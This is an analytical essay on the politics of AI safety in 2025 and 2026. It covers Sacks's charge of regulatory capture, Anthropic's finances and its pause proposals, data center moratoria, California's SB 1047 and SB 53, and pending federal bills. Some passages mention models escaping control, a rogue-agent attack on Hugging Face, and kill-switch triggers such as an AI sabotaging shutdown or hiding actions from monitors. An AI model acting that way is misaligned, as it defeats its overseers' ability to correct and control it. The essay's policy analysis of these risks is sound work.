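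The American change was more openly political. On June 3, 2025, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". He promised both to free innovators from these standards and to keep AI secure by national security standards, and Carvao (2025) found the two promises somewhat contradictory. The center still tests models for help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. The advocacy group ARI saw the center as the institute's "core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

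Lutnick limited the center's evaluations to "demonstrable risks". Testers could still check whether a model gives useful advice about a pathogen, but the limit could exclude loss of control, because nobody can demonstrate in advance that a future model will escape. Kyle's letter allowed more scope for considering that danger.

Both governments singled out bias or speech as something they did not want from a safety institute, so the word "safety" probably did lose some support because of its broad meaning. But Kyle also presented the change as a way to "grow the economy", and Fortune (2025) noted that he closely echoed the American administration's warnings against too much caution. A government that wanted to sound friendlier to industry might have dropped the word even if nobody had applied it to bias.

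### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was at first fairly mild in his criticism of Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account, quotes him from May 2025 on All-In, a podcast he co-hosts. He called widespread job loss and a superintelligence beyond human control "legitimate things to worry about", but he thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept announcing the most sensational version of such concerns, and he suspected an "agenda".

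In October, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay describing AI as "more akin to something grown than something made", Sacks accused him of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks was alleging that Anthropic was frightening the government into passing rules that would hold back its smaller rivals.

By August 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google were backing an industry-funded body to set standards for AI, modeled on the one that oversees American brokerage firms. Sacks said it would test and approve models before release, and attacked it as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait in line for driver's licenses. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, describes how Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk stalled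 the plan by telling Trump their concerns, including that it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Their objection is some of the better evidence for Sacks's charge, because competitors often notice first when a rule favors someone else. However, they also had their own reasons to object, since Meta and Musk's companies would have had to submit their models too, and Nvidia sells more chips when AI development doesn't slow down.

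Then Amodei proposed that the industry "pace the frontier", meaning slow development of its strongest models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Sacks replied on September 13, "go ahead" (reprinted in Townhall, 2026). He argued that the two companies had a duopoly and needed nobody's permission. He said they would earn goodwill by slowing down, but if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". To discipline the companies, he wanted product liability, under which injured people can sue, rather than an approval system. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, pointed out that Europe had already chosen strict liability, with rules starting on December 9.

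An executive who sincerely feared catastrophe might still fail Sacks's test of sincerity by refusing to slow down, because a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a rival and leave the world no safer. Sacks told the two companies to "agree not to build" superintelligence, yet mocked them for wanting relief from antitrust law, which exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back products.

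Liability also has a limit, because a disaster could do more damage than a company can pay for. If courts valued each death at $10 million, a disaster that killed 100,000 people would cost $1 trillion. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in June, so the company could not pay even if it sold everything it owned. Someone who wants AI systems checked before release may therefore be thinking about disasters too large for any company to compensate for.

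Twelve days after Sacks's challenge, OpenAI announced its pause in training its most capable models, so it had done some of what he asked without waiting for a law. Judging by Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, the talk of slowing down also hurt the companies' business.

### Whether Anthropic's leaders mean it

Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, had answered Sacks in October 2025. After years of weighing what companies told him, he judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" (Albergotti, 2025). He thought the two sides really disagreed about the technology. Sacks expected gradual progress, while Clark thought AI might learn to improve itself and then advance much faster.

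Readers can't check Albergotti's judgment of character, but he also reported an objection that would hold even if he was right. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, agreed that Anthropic's employees were worried, but said the company benefited from presenting safety as a problem it could solve. In his view, its example "makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Anthropic's leaders could therefore be both bootleggers and Baptists, whom Yandle described as different people.

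Zvi Mowshowitz argues that AI companies' behavior is evidence against the claim that they spread fear for profit. When the research group Palisade released interviews with current and former AI company employees about the risk of extinction, most of those who spoke had already left. He says that companies, especially Anthropic, discourage current staff from discussing the subject, mainly through social pressure but sometimes by withholding permission. A company that wanted to profit from fear would hardly silence its most frightened employees, and they would not have to quit to speak.

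This is evidence against the idea that extinction warnings are general marketing. It is weaker evidence against the charge of regulatory capture, because a company seeking a particular rule might want only its chief executive to speak. The silence was also incomplete. On the September evening when Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of human extinction within the decade above 10 percent.

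According to the Hindustan Times, ethics officials made Sacks's venture firm sell some of its AI holdings when he joined the government. The firm still owns stakes in Musk's SpaceX and in many AI start-ups. Some administration officials privately researched whether he could profit from blocking regulation. These holdings give him a financial motive, as Andreessen's did in 2023 and as Anthropic's sales do for Amodei, but none of these motives is evidence about whether a model is dangerous.

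Sacks attacked safety advocates more than he attacked populists, although populists are often more hostile to technology. In autumn 2025 Leicht argued that attacking safety advocates was "politically safe" because the Republican Party had no "AI safety senators". He thought powerful Republicans would have turned on Sacks if he had been as dismissive about lost jobs or children's mental health. If Leicht is right, safety advocates were easy targets that year because they had too few allies, which is the opposite of the usual worry about mixed coalitions.

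### An "orchestrated" resignation

Coxon's post on September 8, 2026, drew more than 123 million views in a day. Sacks told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks had suggested the resignation was "orchestrated".

The pro-Sacks newsletter writer amuse makes this case in *Follow the Power*. *The Wall Street Journal* published its exclusive about 18 minutes before Coxon's post, and staff from three advocacy groups shared the post with comments within 15 minutes of its appearance. A fund associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn had recommended grants to two of those groups, including $516,000 for Encode, and Tallinn had led an early investment round in Anthropic. But amuse concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone's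 post.

Coxon probably did brief the newspaper in advance, as people with a story often do. The shared funding shows that the groups are less independent of one another than a casual reader might think. But Coxon accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, which doesn't fit well with a plot to benefit the company. The fairest criticism in *Follow the Power* is that Coxon revealed no hidden incident. When WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he said, "No, not yet," so readers had to judge his warning as a forecast.

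Leicht had presented Encode as a model of a narrow group that outsiders would not connect with AI safety. Within a year, a hostile writer listed Encode's grants as proof of a network.

### The same suspicion from the left

Two days after Sacks's challenge, the left-leaning magazine The American Prospect published a similar argument. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested that the real reason for a slowdown could be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money. They called the public mood "mass panic" and the companies' plans to coordinate "cartelization". Like Sacks, they thought existing laws would be enough.

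The suspicion is reasonable because training the next model is very expensive, and if every leading company slows down together, each saves money without falling behind. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) shows how much money is involved, using figures from a November filing.

| Anthropic, quarter ending in September | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.4 billion | $17 billion |
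| Net loss | $12.1 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Loss for each dollar of revenue | $8.64 | $1.37 |

The loss nearly doubled, which supports the Prospect's argument. But revenue grew twelvefold, so the loss per dollar of revenue fell by more than 80%. Anthropic also expects to spend about $448 billion on its commitments before the end of 2030, and it told investors that it needs "significant" revenue growth to meet its obligations. Delaying better models would make that growth harder.

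The timing also makes a shortage of money less likely to be the main reason. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had just raised $65 billion when it first suggested, on June 5, that the world should have the option to pause. Altman's decision in September to postpone selling OpenAI's shares to the public is harder to interpret. He cited safety, and a company desperate for cash would normally want the sale, but one with disappointing accounts might prefer to keep them private longer.

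Albergotti himself moved toward a financial explanation in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026), where he wrote that a costly race for the biggest models might be a poor sales pitch. This is compatible with his earlier judgment, because executives can believe a warning and still choose to act on it when that suits the business.

Sanders took up the extinction argument, and his association with Yudkowsky lost him some credit with others on the left. An essay published by the LPE Project, a network of left-leaning legal scholars, criticized him for "flirtations with an AI doom-monger" and suggested that he saw the chance of an "alliance of convenience".

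### Approval as censorship

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026. In a podcast released four days later, David Sacks put the chance that they would make a major push for AI legislation at 100 percent. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports that he expected Congress to create a federal department of AI, which would review every frontier model and block its release until the company had dealt with the regulators' concerns. He expected those concerns to be about misinformation and "dissonant thought", and the result to be a censorship state "turbocharged by superintelligence".

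A law as vague as the approval clause in Sanders's data-center bill could be used to censor political speech, and Trump's order on "woke" AI shows that Republicans also want influence over what models write. Censorship would be much harder under a law that limited testers to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Britain has set a precedent, as Kyle stated in writing that his institute's work would not cover bias or speech. If Congress did the same and Sacks still objected, he would probably be less concerned about censorship than about having an approval requirement at all.

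The government has also shown that it can stop a model without an approval law. On June 12, 2026, Lutnick's office ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. It says it received about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics. Lutnick's office cited national security, though a year earlier he had complained about regulation in the guise of national security. Sacks defended the administration the next day. A bipartisan proposal then under negotiation would name the permitted grounds for stopping a model and let companies appeal to a court. Such a statute might restrain officials more than the present arrangement does.

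### One label for all the critics

Trump treats critics of AI and opponents of data centers as a single group. "There is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers," he wrote on September 14, adding that only China was happy about it. *The Birth of a Panic* (2026), published by the conservative site PJ Media, lists opposition to both among "successive waves of hysteria", along with climate change, fear of nuclear power, "systemic racism" and COVID.

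People worried about borrowed arguments predict this damage, since readers of such a list have no reason to consider the extinction argument separately. But AI safety researchers had never campaigned on most of the subjects PJ Media named. A hostile writer can group researchers with any cause he dislikes, so keeping a distance from data-center campaigns would have protected them only partly.

Recent US intelligence documents warn of "anti-tech violent extremist activity" against data centers, according to *Critics of AI Aren’t Anti-Tech Extremists* in the socialist magazine Jacobin. Jacobin objects that the category of "anti-tech extremism" lumps together concerns as different as water, jobs, surveillance and corporate power. It calls the label a shortcut to silencing critics and freeing technology companies from democratic control.

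Taken literally, the phrase about violence covers only violence, and the police should try to prevent arson at a data center for the same reason as at a bank. The objection becomes strong if officials also use the label for people who hold signs or speak at planning meetings. Those people may then stay away, and a county board may give less weight to those who come. People who fear extinction have extra reason to worry about the label, because the argument that AI could kill everyone can sound like a justification for violence even when the speaker rejects violence. Officials could easily quote John Sherman's remark about burning down the labs in such a document.

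### Correcting allies and avoiding other causes

Andy Masley thinks safety advocates should publicly correct false claims about data centers even when the claims help turn people against AI companies. He cites, for example, an influential headline about a data center "guzzling" water while local taps ran dry. He says the story was about the building's construction, but a hurried reader would assume that its normal operation had drained the wells.

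Masley argues that AI safety advocates need a record of accuracy on simple facts because they are already asking people to accept something extraordinary. He adds that weak statistics would attract recruits who don't check statistics. He also thinks that claims about AI's water use make the main argument harder to believe. People who have been told that a chatbot wastefully drains rivers tend to conclude that it is useless, and then they won't consider that it might become dangerously capable.

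Masley has felt the downside of association himself. He had been worrying about AI since 2016, but at a discussion last year a panelist asked whether effective altruists, whose charitable movement produced much of the AI safety field, were "just hopping on the AI bandwagon". One remark is weak evidence, but it is a direct example of someone mistaking a long-held concern for part of a newer backlash.

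Masley knows of no AI safety group that spreads the false water claims, and nobody senior in the field has asked him to stop correcting them. One of his readers doubted that honesty helps, since invented stories about effective altruists circulate anyway. Correcting an ally just before a close vote could also lose the vote. Masley's argument is strongest for people who expect to give warnings for many years and need the public to believe the later ones.

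*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recommends that the AI safety movement stay out of politics its cause doesn't require. In the essay's analogy, an astronomer discovers an asteroid with a 50 percent chance of hitting Earth and warns Congress, but also posts constantly about zoning, which leads people to wonder how real the asteroid is. The essay calls the politics a cause can't avoid, such as treaties and rules on computing power, "load-bearing", and all other politics "hobby politics". It argues that hobby politics reduces the credibility of the whole movement.

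This distinction is hard to apply to data centers. If a safety researcher supports a national halt to their construction because it would slow AI, her political position rests on her safety argument. If she also complains about noise from a local data center, she has taken up a second cause, though reporters may quote both statements in the same article.

The essay's main evidence is climate change, which became a partisan issue although its advocates appealed to concern for everyone's children. But it also attributes the divide to industries that spent billions to make climate look like a left-wing cause, and to remedies that happened to suit the left. Staying silent about zoning would not have changed either factor. Commenters raised other problems. One noted that almost half of prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, favor climate action, so the issue divides voters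 less neatly by party than the essay suggests. Another thought that avoiding the left had done more harm, because it left safety-minded people too trusting of the companies they went to work for. The reply was that much of the left considers AI "a scam" and would make a poor ally for people who think it may become overwhelmingly powerful.

### What changed in autumn 2026

Congress was listening to safety researchers more by late 2026, even though the data-center campaign had more than 500 member groups and Sacks had been making his accusations for over a year. This suggests that association with other causes had not badly damaged the researchers' credibility there.

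Some lawmakers were uneasy about AI before the autumn. Rep. Min's office's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House roundtable in April where members of both parties voiced fears of destruction. They also raised narrower worries, such as pornographic deepfakes and an AI system that might, on moral grounds, keep US forces from taking lethal action. That spring, White House officials were alarmed to realize that Anthropic's Mythos model could be used to launch cyberattacks, and one told *The Wall Street Journal* that it was a "red flashing light". The attack on Hugging Face in July added to their fear of models escaping control.

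After Coxon resigned, Nate Soares, who had previously struggled to get lawmakers' attention, went to Washington to see one representative. About six came by, asking questions such as "How much time do we have?" A Senate subcommittee then held a hearing on rogue AI agents, with witnesses including the heads of METR and Apollo Research, two organizations that test models for dangerous behavior. Sacks had said publicly only weeks earlier that METR was not really independent. An enthusiastic viewer quoted by Zvi thought that senators of both parties understood the incidents well, although each had a favorite policy to promote. One of the senators was Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican from Missouri, so Leicht's remark that there were no AI safety senators was already out of date.

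In November 2026, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose name includes "safety", a word that two governments had dropped in 2025. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also reports an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The poll combined the two subjects, so it can't show how many of those voters were thinking about dangerous models.

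The order of these developments suggests that, at least in Congress, events mattered more than whom safety advocates associated with. Lawmakers had heard the arguments and the accusations for months, and they acted after agents attacked a company and an insider resigned. Argument still played a part, since Yudkowsky and Soares's book had, before either event, persuaded Representative Greg Casar, who wrote the superintelligence ban with Sanders. Nobody can tell whether Congress would have responded sooner, or with more Republicans, if safety advocates had never appeared beside opponents of data centers.

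The incidents did not have the same effect on Trump. His senior aides spent months trying to convince him of the danger, but in September he still said that the only regulation AI needed was a "strong and smart president". The association between safety arguments and other movements may have contributed to his belief in a conspiracy against AI and data centers. But he also wanted to beat China, and technology executives who opposed new rules could phone him, so he might have rejected the warnings even if only safety researchers had made them.

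## What mixed coalitions have passed, blocked and displaced

By late 2026 many members of Congress were listening to safety researchers, but Congress had not passed a law on frontier models. California's legislature passed one in 2024, with support from actors, feminists and campaigners against poverty, but the governor vetoed it. Similar alliances have since defeated a federal ban on state AI laws and delayed billions of dollars of construction, so what they have won can now be compared with what safety researchers wanted.

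### California's two attempts

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 (2024) would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train. A developer would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor and keep the ability to shut its model down. The state attorney general could have sued a developer that broke these rules and caused a disaster, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage.

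The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and Encode sponsored SB 1047 together with Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on poverty and corporate power. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women urged Governor Newsom to sign it, as did more than 100 people from film, television and music. The bill would not have protected acting jobs, so the union does not appear to have borrowed safety arguments for its own ends, though it may have hoped that one law restraining AI companies would make the next one easier to pass.

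Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that a rule based on a model's size and cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous and give the public a false sense of security. Twelve days earlier, he had signed two bills limiting digital copies of performers, which SAG-AFTRA wanted for its own members. The union got its own demands while the coalition's shared demand, SB 1047, failed, much as Leicht would have predicted. But opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta is a simpler explanation for the veto.

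Wiener returned with a narrower bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. Large developers must now publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state and not punish whistleblowers. The law does not require an auditor or a way to shut a model down, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. Encode and the economic campaigners sponsored this bill too, so the main change was in their demands. Anthropic endorsed the bill. Wiener has since won a seat in Congress, where he proposes federal safety standards with independent verification, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

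### Ninety-nine votes to one

While SB 53 was still before the legislature, Republicans in Washington nearly blocked state AI laws for ten years. In spring 2025 they put a moratorium on such laws into President Trump's budget bill. Woolf reports that opposition grew only after the House had passed the bill. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said she had voted for it without knowing the moratorium was in it.

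Texas state senator Angela Paxton objected that the moratorium would undo a law her state had just passed to protect children, and that the Texas legislature would not meet again for two years. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors defended the states' power to protect their citizens. Greene called the moratorium a violation of states' rights. Steve Bannon also opposed it, as did Senators Ed Markey and Bernie Sanders and union leaders on the left. None of the Republicans' main complaints depended on AI escaping human control.

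Backers of the moratorium on state AI laws needed only a simple majority in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 of 100 seats. If every Democrat voted to remove it, four Republican votes would be enough to strike it. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson already opposed it. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz of Texas that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws, but Bannon and others protested to her office and the deal collapsed. She and the Democrat Maria Cantwell then offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate passed the amendment on July 1 by 99 votes to 1.

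The margin exaggerates how strongly senators felt. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that lobbies on AI risk, told Woolf that everyone had realized the votes weren't there. Cruz himself voted for the amendment. The real contest was over a handful of Republicans, and the people known to have pressured Blackburn were populists.

Safety groups also worked against the moratorium on state AI laws, but nobody has measured how much they contributed. Chris MacKenzie of ARI credited Hawley as one of the first lawmakers to call for killing it. Private lobbying leaves few traces, so the groups may have done more than the public record shows. Still, the objections about children and states' rights seem sufficient to explain the result.

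This is the strongest case for mixed coalitions. People who feared catastrophe gained a great deal from allies who mostly had other concerns, because Newsom could sign SB 53 three months later and New York could pass a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. The alliance also had an easy task, because its members only had to agree on what they opposed. A parent and a researcher who want different AI laws can both want their state to keep the power to pass one.

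After the coalition's victory in Congress, the administration kept pursuing preemption, the displacement of state laws by federal law. Congress left a similar provision out of its annual defense bill in December 2025, but Trump then signed an executive order that created the task force to sue states and withheld some broadband money from those with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy under which federal rules could override laws like Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute.

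### What opponents of data centers have stopped

Local campaigns have had more visible results. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* estimates that projects worth at least $156 billion were "blocked or delayed" in 2025, amid local opposition, lawsuits and temporary bans. Some of these projects may just open late, so the figure is not the value of canceled projects.

The number of projects is less certain. A count of 48 often accompanies the $156 billion, but the update's summary gives only the dollar figure. In the first three months of 2026, opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 more projects, worth about $130 billion. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) says this was roughly the same number of projects as in all of 2025, which would rule out 48. PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* (2026) says that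 the value nearly matched the previous year's. The PYMNTS version is more likely, since $130 billion is fairly close to $156 billion, and it is consistent with a count of 48. If 48 is right, opponents blocked or delayed more projects in those three months than in all of 2025, but the average value per project fell from about $3.3 billion to $1.7 billion. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

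On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered the first statewide moratorium on new large data centers. The order pauses state environmental permits for up to a year for sites using at least 50 megawatts (Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*). During that time, officials are supposed to work out how to measure the centers' environmental effects, including their use of electricity and water (Scientific American's *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*).

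Oregon's governor also halted state permits, and Greg Abbott of Texas paused new ones before he lost his election. California and Pennsylvania chose regulations that allow building to continue. Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, an opinion piece by campaigners who want the moratorium together with a ban on superintelligence, reports all four decisions. Business Standard's *Why Democrats' win in US midterms could spell trouble* reports that in November at least 14 municipalities in Ohio approved bans or restrictions on data centers, and eight in Maine approved temporary halts.

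Hochul could justify New York's order with concerns about electricity and water alone, so she did not need to use an argument about extinction. The more important question for safety researchers is whether such halts slow the development of dangerous models.

### Five to ten hours

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimates that a one-year ban on data centers in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Masley, who cites the estimate without giving its inputs, adds that it assumes nobody builds the blocked data centers elsewhere, so the real delay would be shorter.

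The result alone gives some idea of the reasoning. A year has 8,760 hours, so 5 to 10 hours is about 0.06 to 0.11 percent of a year. If Narayanan had in mind an average state, with one-fiftieth of American construction, then losing 2 percent of a year's construction would set progress back by about a thousandth of a year. This is plausible because companies would keep the computers they already have, many new data centers serve customers instead of training models, and researchers make progress by finding better methods too.

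Texas has 25 to 30 percent of planned American data center capacity, about 12 to 15 times the average state's share. If the delay grew in proportion, a one-year ban there would cause a delay of between two and a half and six days. But if other states built nine-tenths of what Texas refused, the delay would shrink to between 6 and 15 hours. Manhattan Institute's *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums* argues that if one state doesn't build data centers, another will.

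Under the same proportions, a one-year national halt would cause a delay of only 10 to 21 days. The proportions probably don't hold at that scale, because a company can work around the loss of one state but not all fifty, and a shortage of computers would become more serious each year it lasted.

### Masley's displacement argument

Masley worries that halts to data center construction could use up the political support that rules for frontier models need. He imagines two candidates, one who wants heavy regulation of AI companies to prevent catastrophe and one who wants to ban data centers. He suspects voters would consider the second tougher on AI. A politician who had supported a ban would already have credit for doing something, and rules for models would then require a second AI bill, which might seem unnecessary.

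Masley also thinks such a halt would restrict the wrong thing. He says companies train their most capable models at perhaps a dozen sites, and he knows of no local campaign that has blocked one. Other restrictions mostly make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users while the models keep improving, so the public would have less experience of what the models can do. Pressure to scatter computers among smaller buildings would also make training harder to monitor.

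Masley makes an exception for a national halt with strict export controls, which he thinks might be good policy. The bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez has both, so his argument applies much more to New York's order than to the bill. But even under the bill, existing data centers could keep training models.

Krueger wants to close that gap by restricting AI chips, which today can both train models and run them. He and a team of 26 researchers propose that factories stop making chips for training and produce "inference-only" chips, which could only run approved models. A government that stole or smuggled these chips could not use them to build a stronger model. Existing chips would also need replacing, and the team estimates that governments could locate and control more than 99.9 percent of them. The remainder could still matter. If there were 20 million chips, 0.1 percent would be 20,000,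 about the size of the clusters that trained leading models in 2022.

Krueger's plan is far better suited to the danger of uncontrolled AI than refusing a building permit, but it offers little to most opponents of data centers, because a building full of inference-only chips would still hum at night and use electricity and water. If those opponents supported his plan anyway, that would be good evidence for his belief that they want a pause in AI development itself.

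### The federal bills

The bills members of Congress proposed in 2026 partly test Masley's argument. If halts to data center construction displace rules for models, politicians who support the halts should be less interested in the rules, or the rules should stall because the halts take their place.

| Measure | What it would do | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Require audits and incident reports; let the commerce secretary stop a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | In House committees; one sponsor is rewriting it |
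| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Make companies keep the ability to shut models down; let Homeland Security order a shutdown | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | Require a kill switch in advanced models on sale | One senator blocked a quick vote in September |
| Bipartisan Senate draft | Impose a duty to prevent harm; let the government block unsafe models; override state AI laws | No agreement before the election |
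| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development | Introduced in September |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214, H.R. 9442) | Halt construction of AI data centers | Introduced in March and June |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Change federal permits; protect electricity customers from data centers' costs | Senate voted 73 to 25 on November 9 to advance it |

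The sponsors' behavior is evidence against displacement. Sanders introduced the superintelligence ban six months after the data center bill. Hawley asked fellow Republicans after the election to back a data center moratorium before they lost their majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). He has also sponsored a bill that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. William Lawrence, a Democrat newly elected in Michigan, built his campaign on opposing local data centers and also called for a pause in AI development. Gina Hinojosa in Texas is the closest match to Masley's imagined candidate, but her focus on data centers is weak evidence of displacement because a governor has more power over building permits than over AI models.

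The model bills also stalled for reasons that had little to do with data centers. In September senators discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). The draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models, but also overridden state AI laws (Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026)). Two weeks later, Everett and Gold reported that Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had reached a standstill (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026)). The House had only one working week left before the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*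 (2026)).

Senator Rand Paul blocked the AI Emergency Button Act, which John Kennedy of Louisiana had tried to pass by unanimous consent. Paul feared that an open-ended requirement would cover search engines and medical software, and he proposed a committee to study superintelligence instead (Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)). A year earlier he had helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws. Both positions are consistent with a distrust of federal mandates, so a senator who opposes preemption may otherwise have little in common with people who want rules for frontier models.

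The AI Kill Switch Act came more from events and safety groups than from a broad alliance. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* lists the AI Policy Network, ARI, ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI among its supporters. The bill revives the shutdown requirement from SB 1047, which failed in California.

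The AI Kill Switch Act's triggers include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown order, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended behavior (Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*). The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. It might therefore not cover the Hugging Face attack that inspired it, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out this gap and reports that Lieu wants the bill passed before the new Congress takes over in January.

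### The fight over the Great American AI Act

Mixed coalitions have affected rules for AI models much more directly through preemption. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have created federal transparency rules for frontier developers, similar to SB 53, and for three years it would have barred states from regulating AI development. States could still have regulated how people use AI.

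More than 100 organizations and individuals signed Check My Ads' letter *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, which urged Congress to reject the act. They included unions, songwriters, parents' groups, Food & Water Watch and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Economic Security California Action, a sponsor of SB 1047, and the Alliance for Secure AI also signed.

The signers argued that states could not regulate the use of AI separately from its development. If a state forbids a model to help someone build a bioweapon, the company has to train the model differently to comply, and could then argue in court that the state was regulating development. Even a lawsuit that the company eventually lost might deter a state with a small legal budget. Whatever else the signers wanted, this reasoning applies as well to the danger of bioweapons as to sexual images of children, which the letter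 also mentions.

The coalition still had a drawback for people concerned mainly with catastrophe, who might have accepted three years without new state laws on AI development in return for national rules on frontier models. A songwriter who depends on a state law against AI imitations would gain almost nothing from that bargain. The signers called the transparency rules legitimate but refused to accept preemption in exchange. However, people concerned mainly with catastrophe may have lost little by rejecting the draft, because it would not have required any company to make its product safe, and a safety group separately told Roll Call that the draft did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

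Obernolte and Trahan replaced the draft in July with the FRONTIER Act. Its emergency powers cover a company's internal use of a model as well as the model's release, which closes a gap in the approval clauses that Sanders and Humans First proposed. The new bill also overrides fewer state laws than the draft did. It keeps state rules for people who use AI and state protections for children, but bars states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

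Those subjects matter most to people who fear catastrophe, and SB 53 covers two of them. Parents and artists had won much of what they wanted, and could have left the safety groups to fight over the rest. Trahan made that much less likely on November 19, when she outlined a version with "floor preemption", under which state laws stronger than the federal one would survive. She has not yet published the text. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte, the bill's leading Republican, had not agreed to the changes, and the bill may lose his support because of them.

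### The new Congress

Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats in January and at least 259 of the 435 in the House. If they all supported a model bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. A veto is a serious possibility, since in September Trump had the leading companies sign a 308-word voluntary safety agreement and praised their "self-policing" (Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*).

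Democrats plan to work on models and data centers at the same time. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* lists safety standards and data center rules among their likely first steps in the Senate. On November 17, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium on new data centers (News From The States' *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026)). Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants the new majority to begin with a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers are considering independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reports and kill switches, but have not agreed on preemption.

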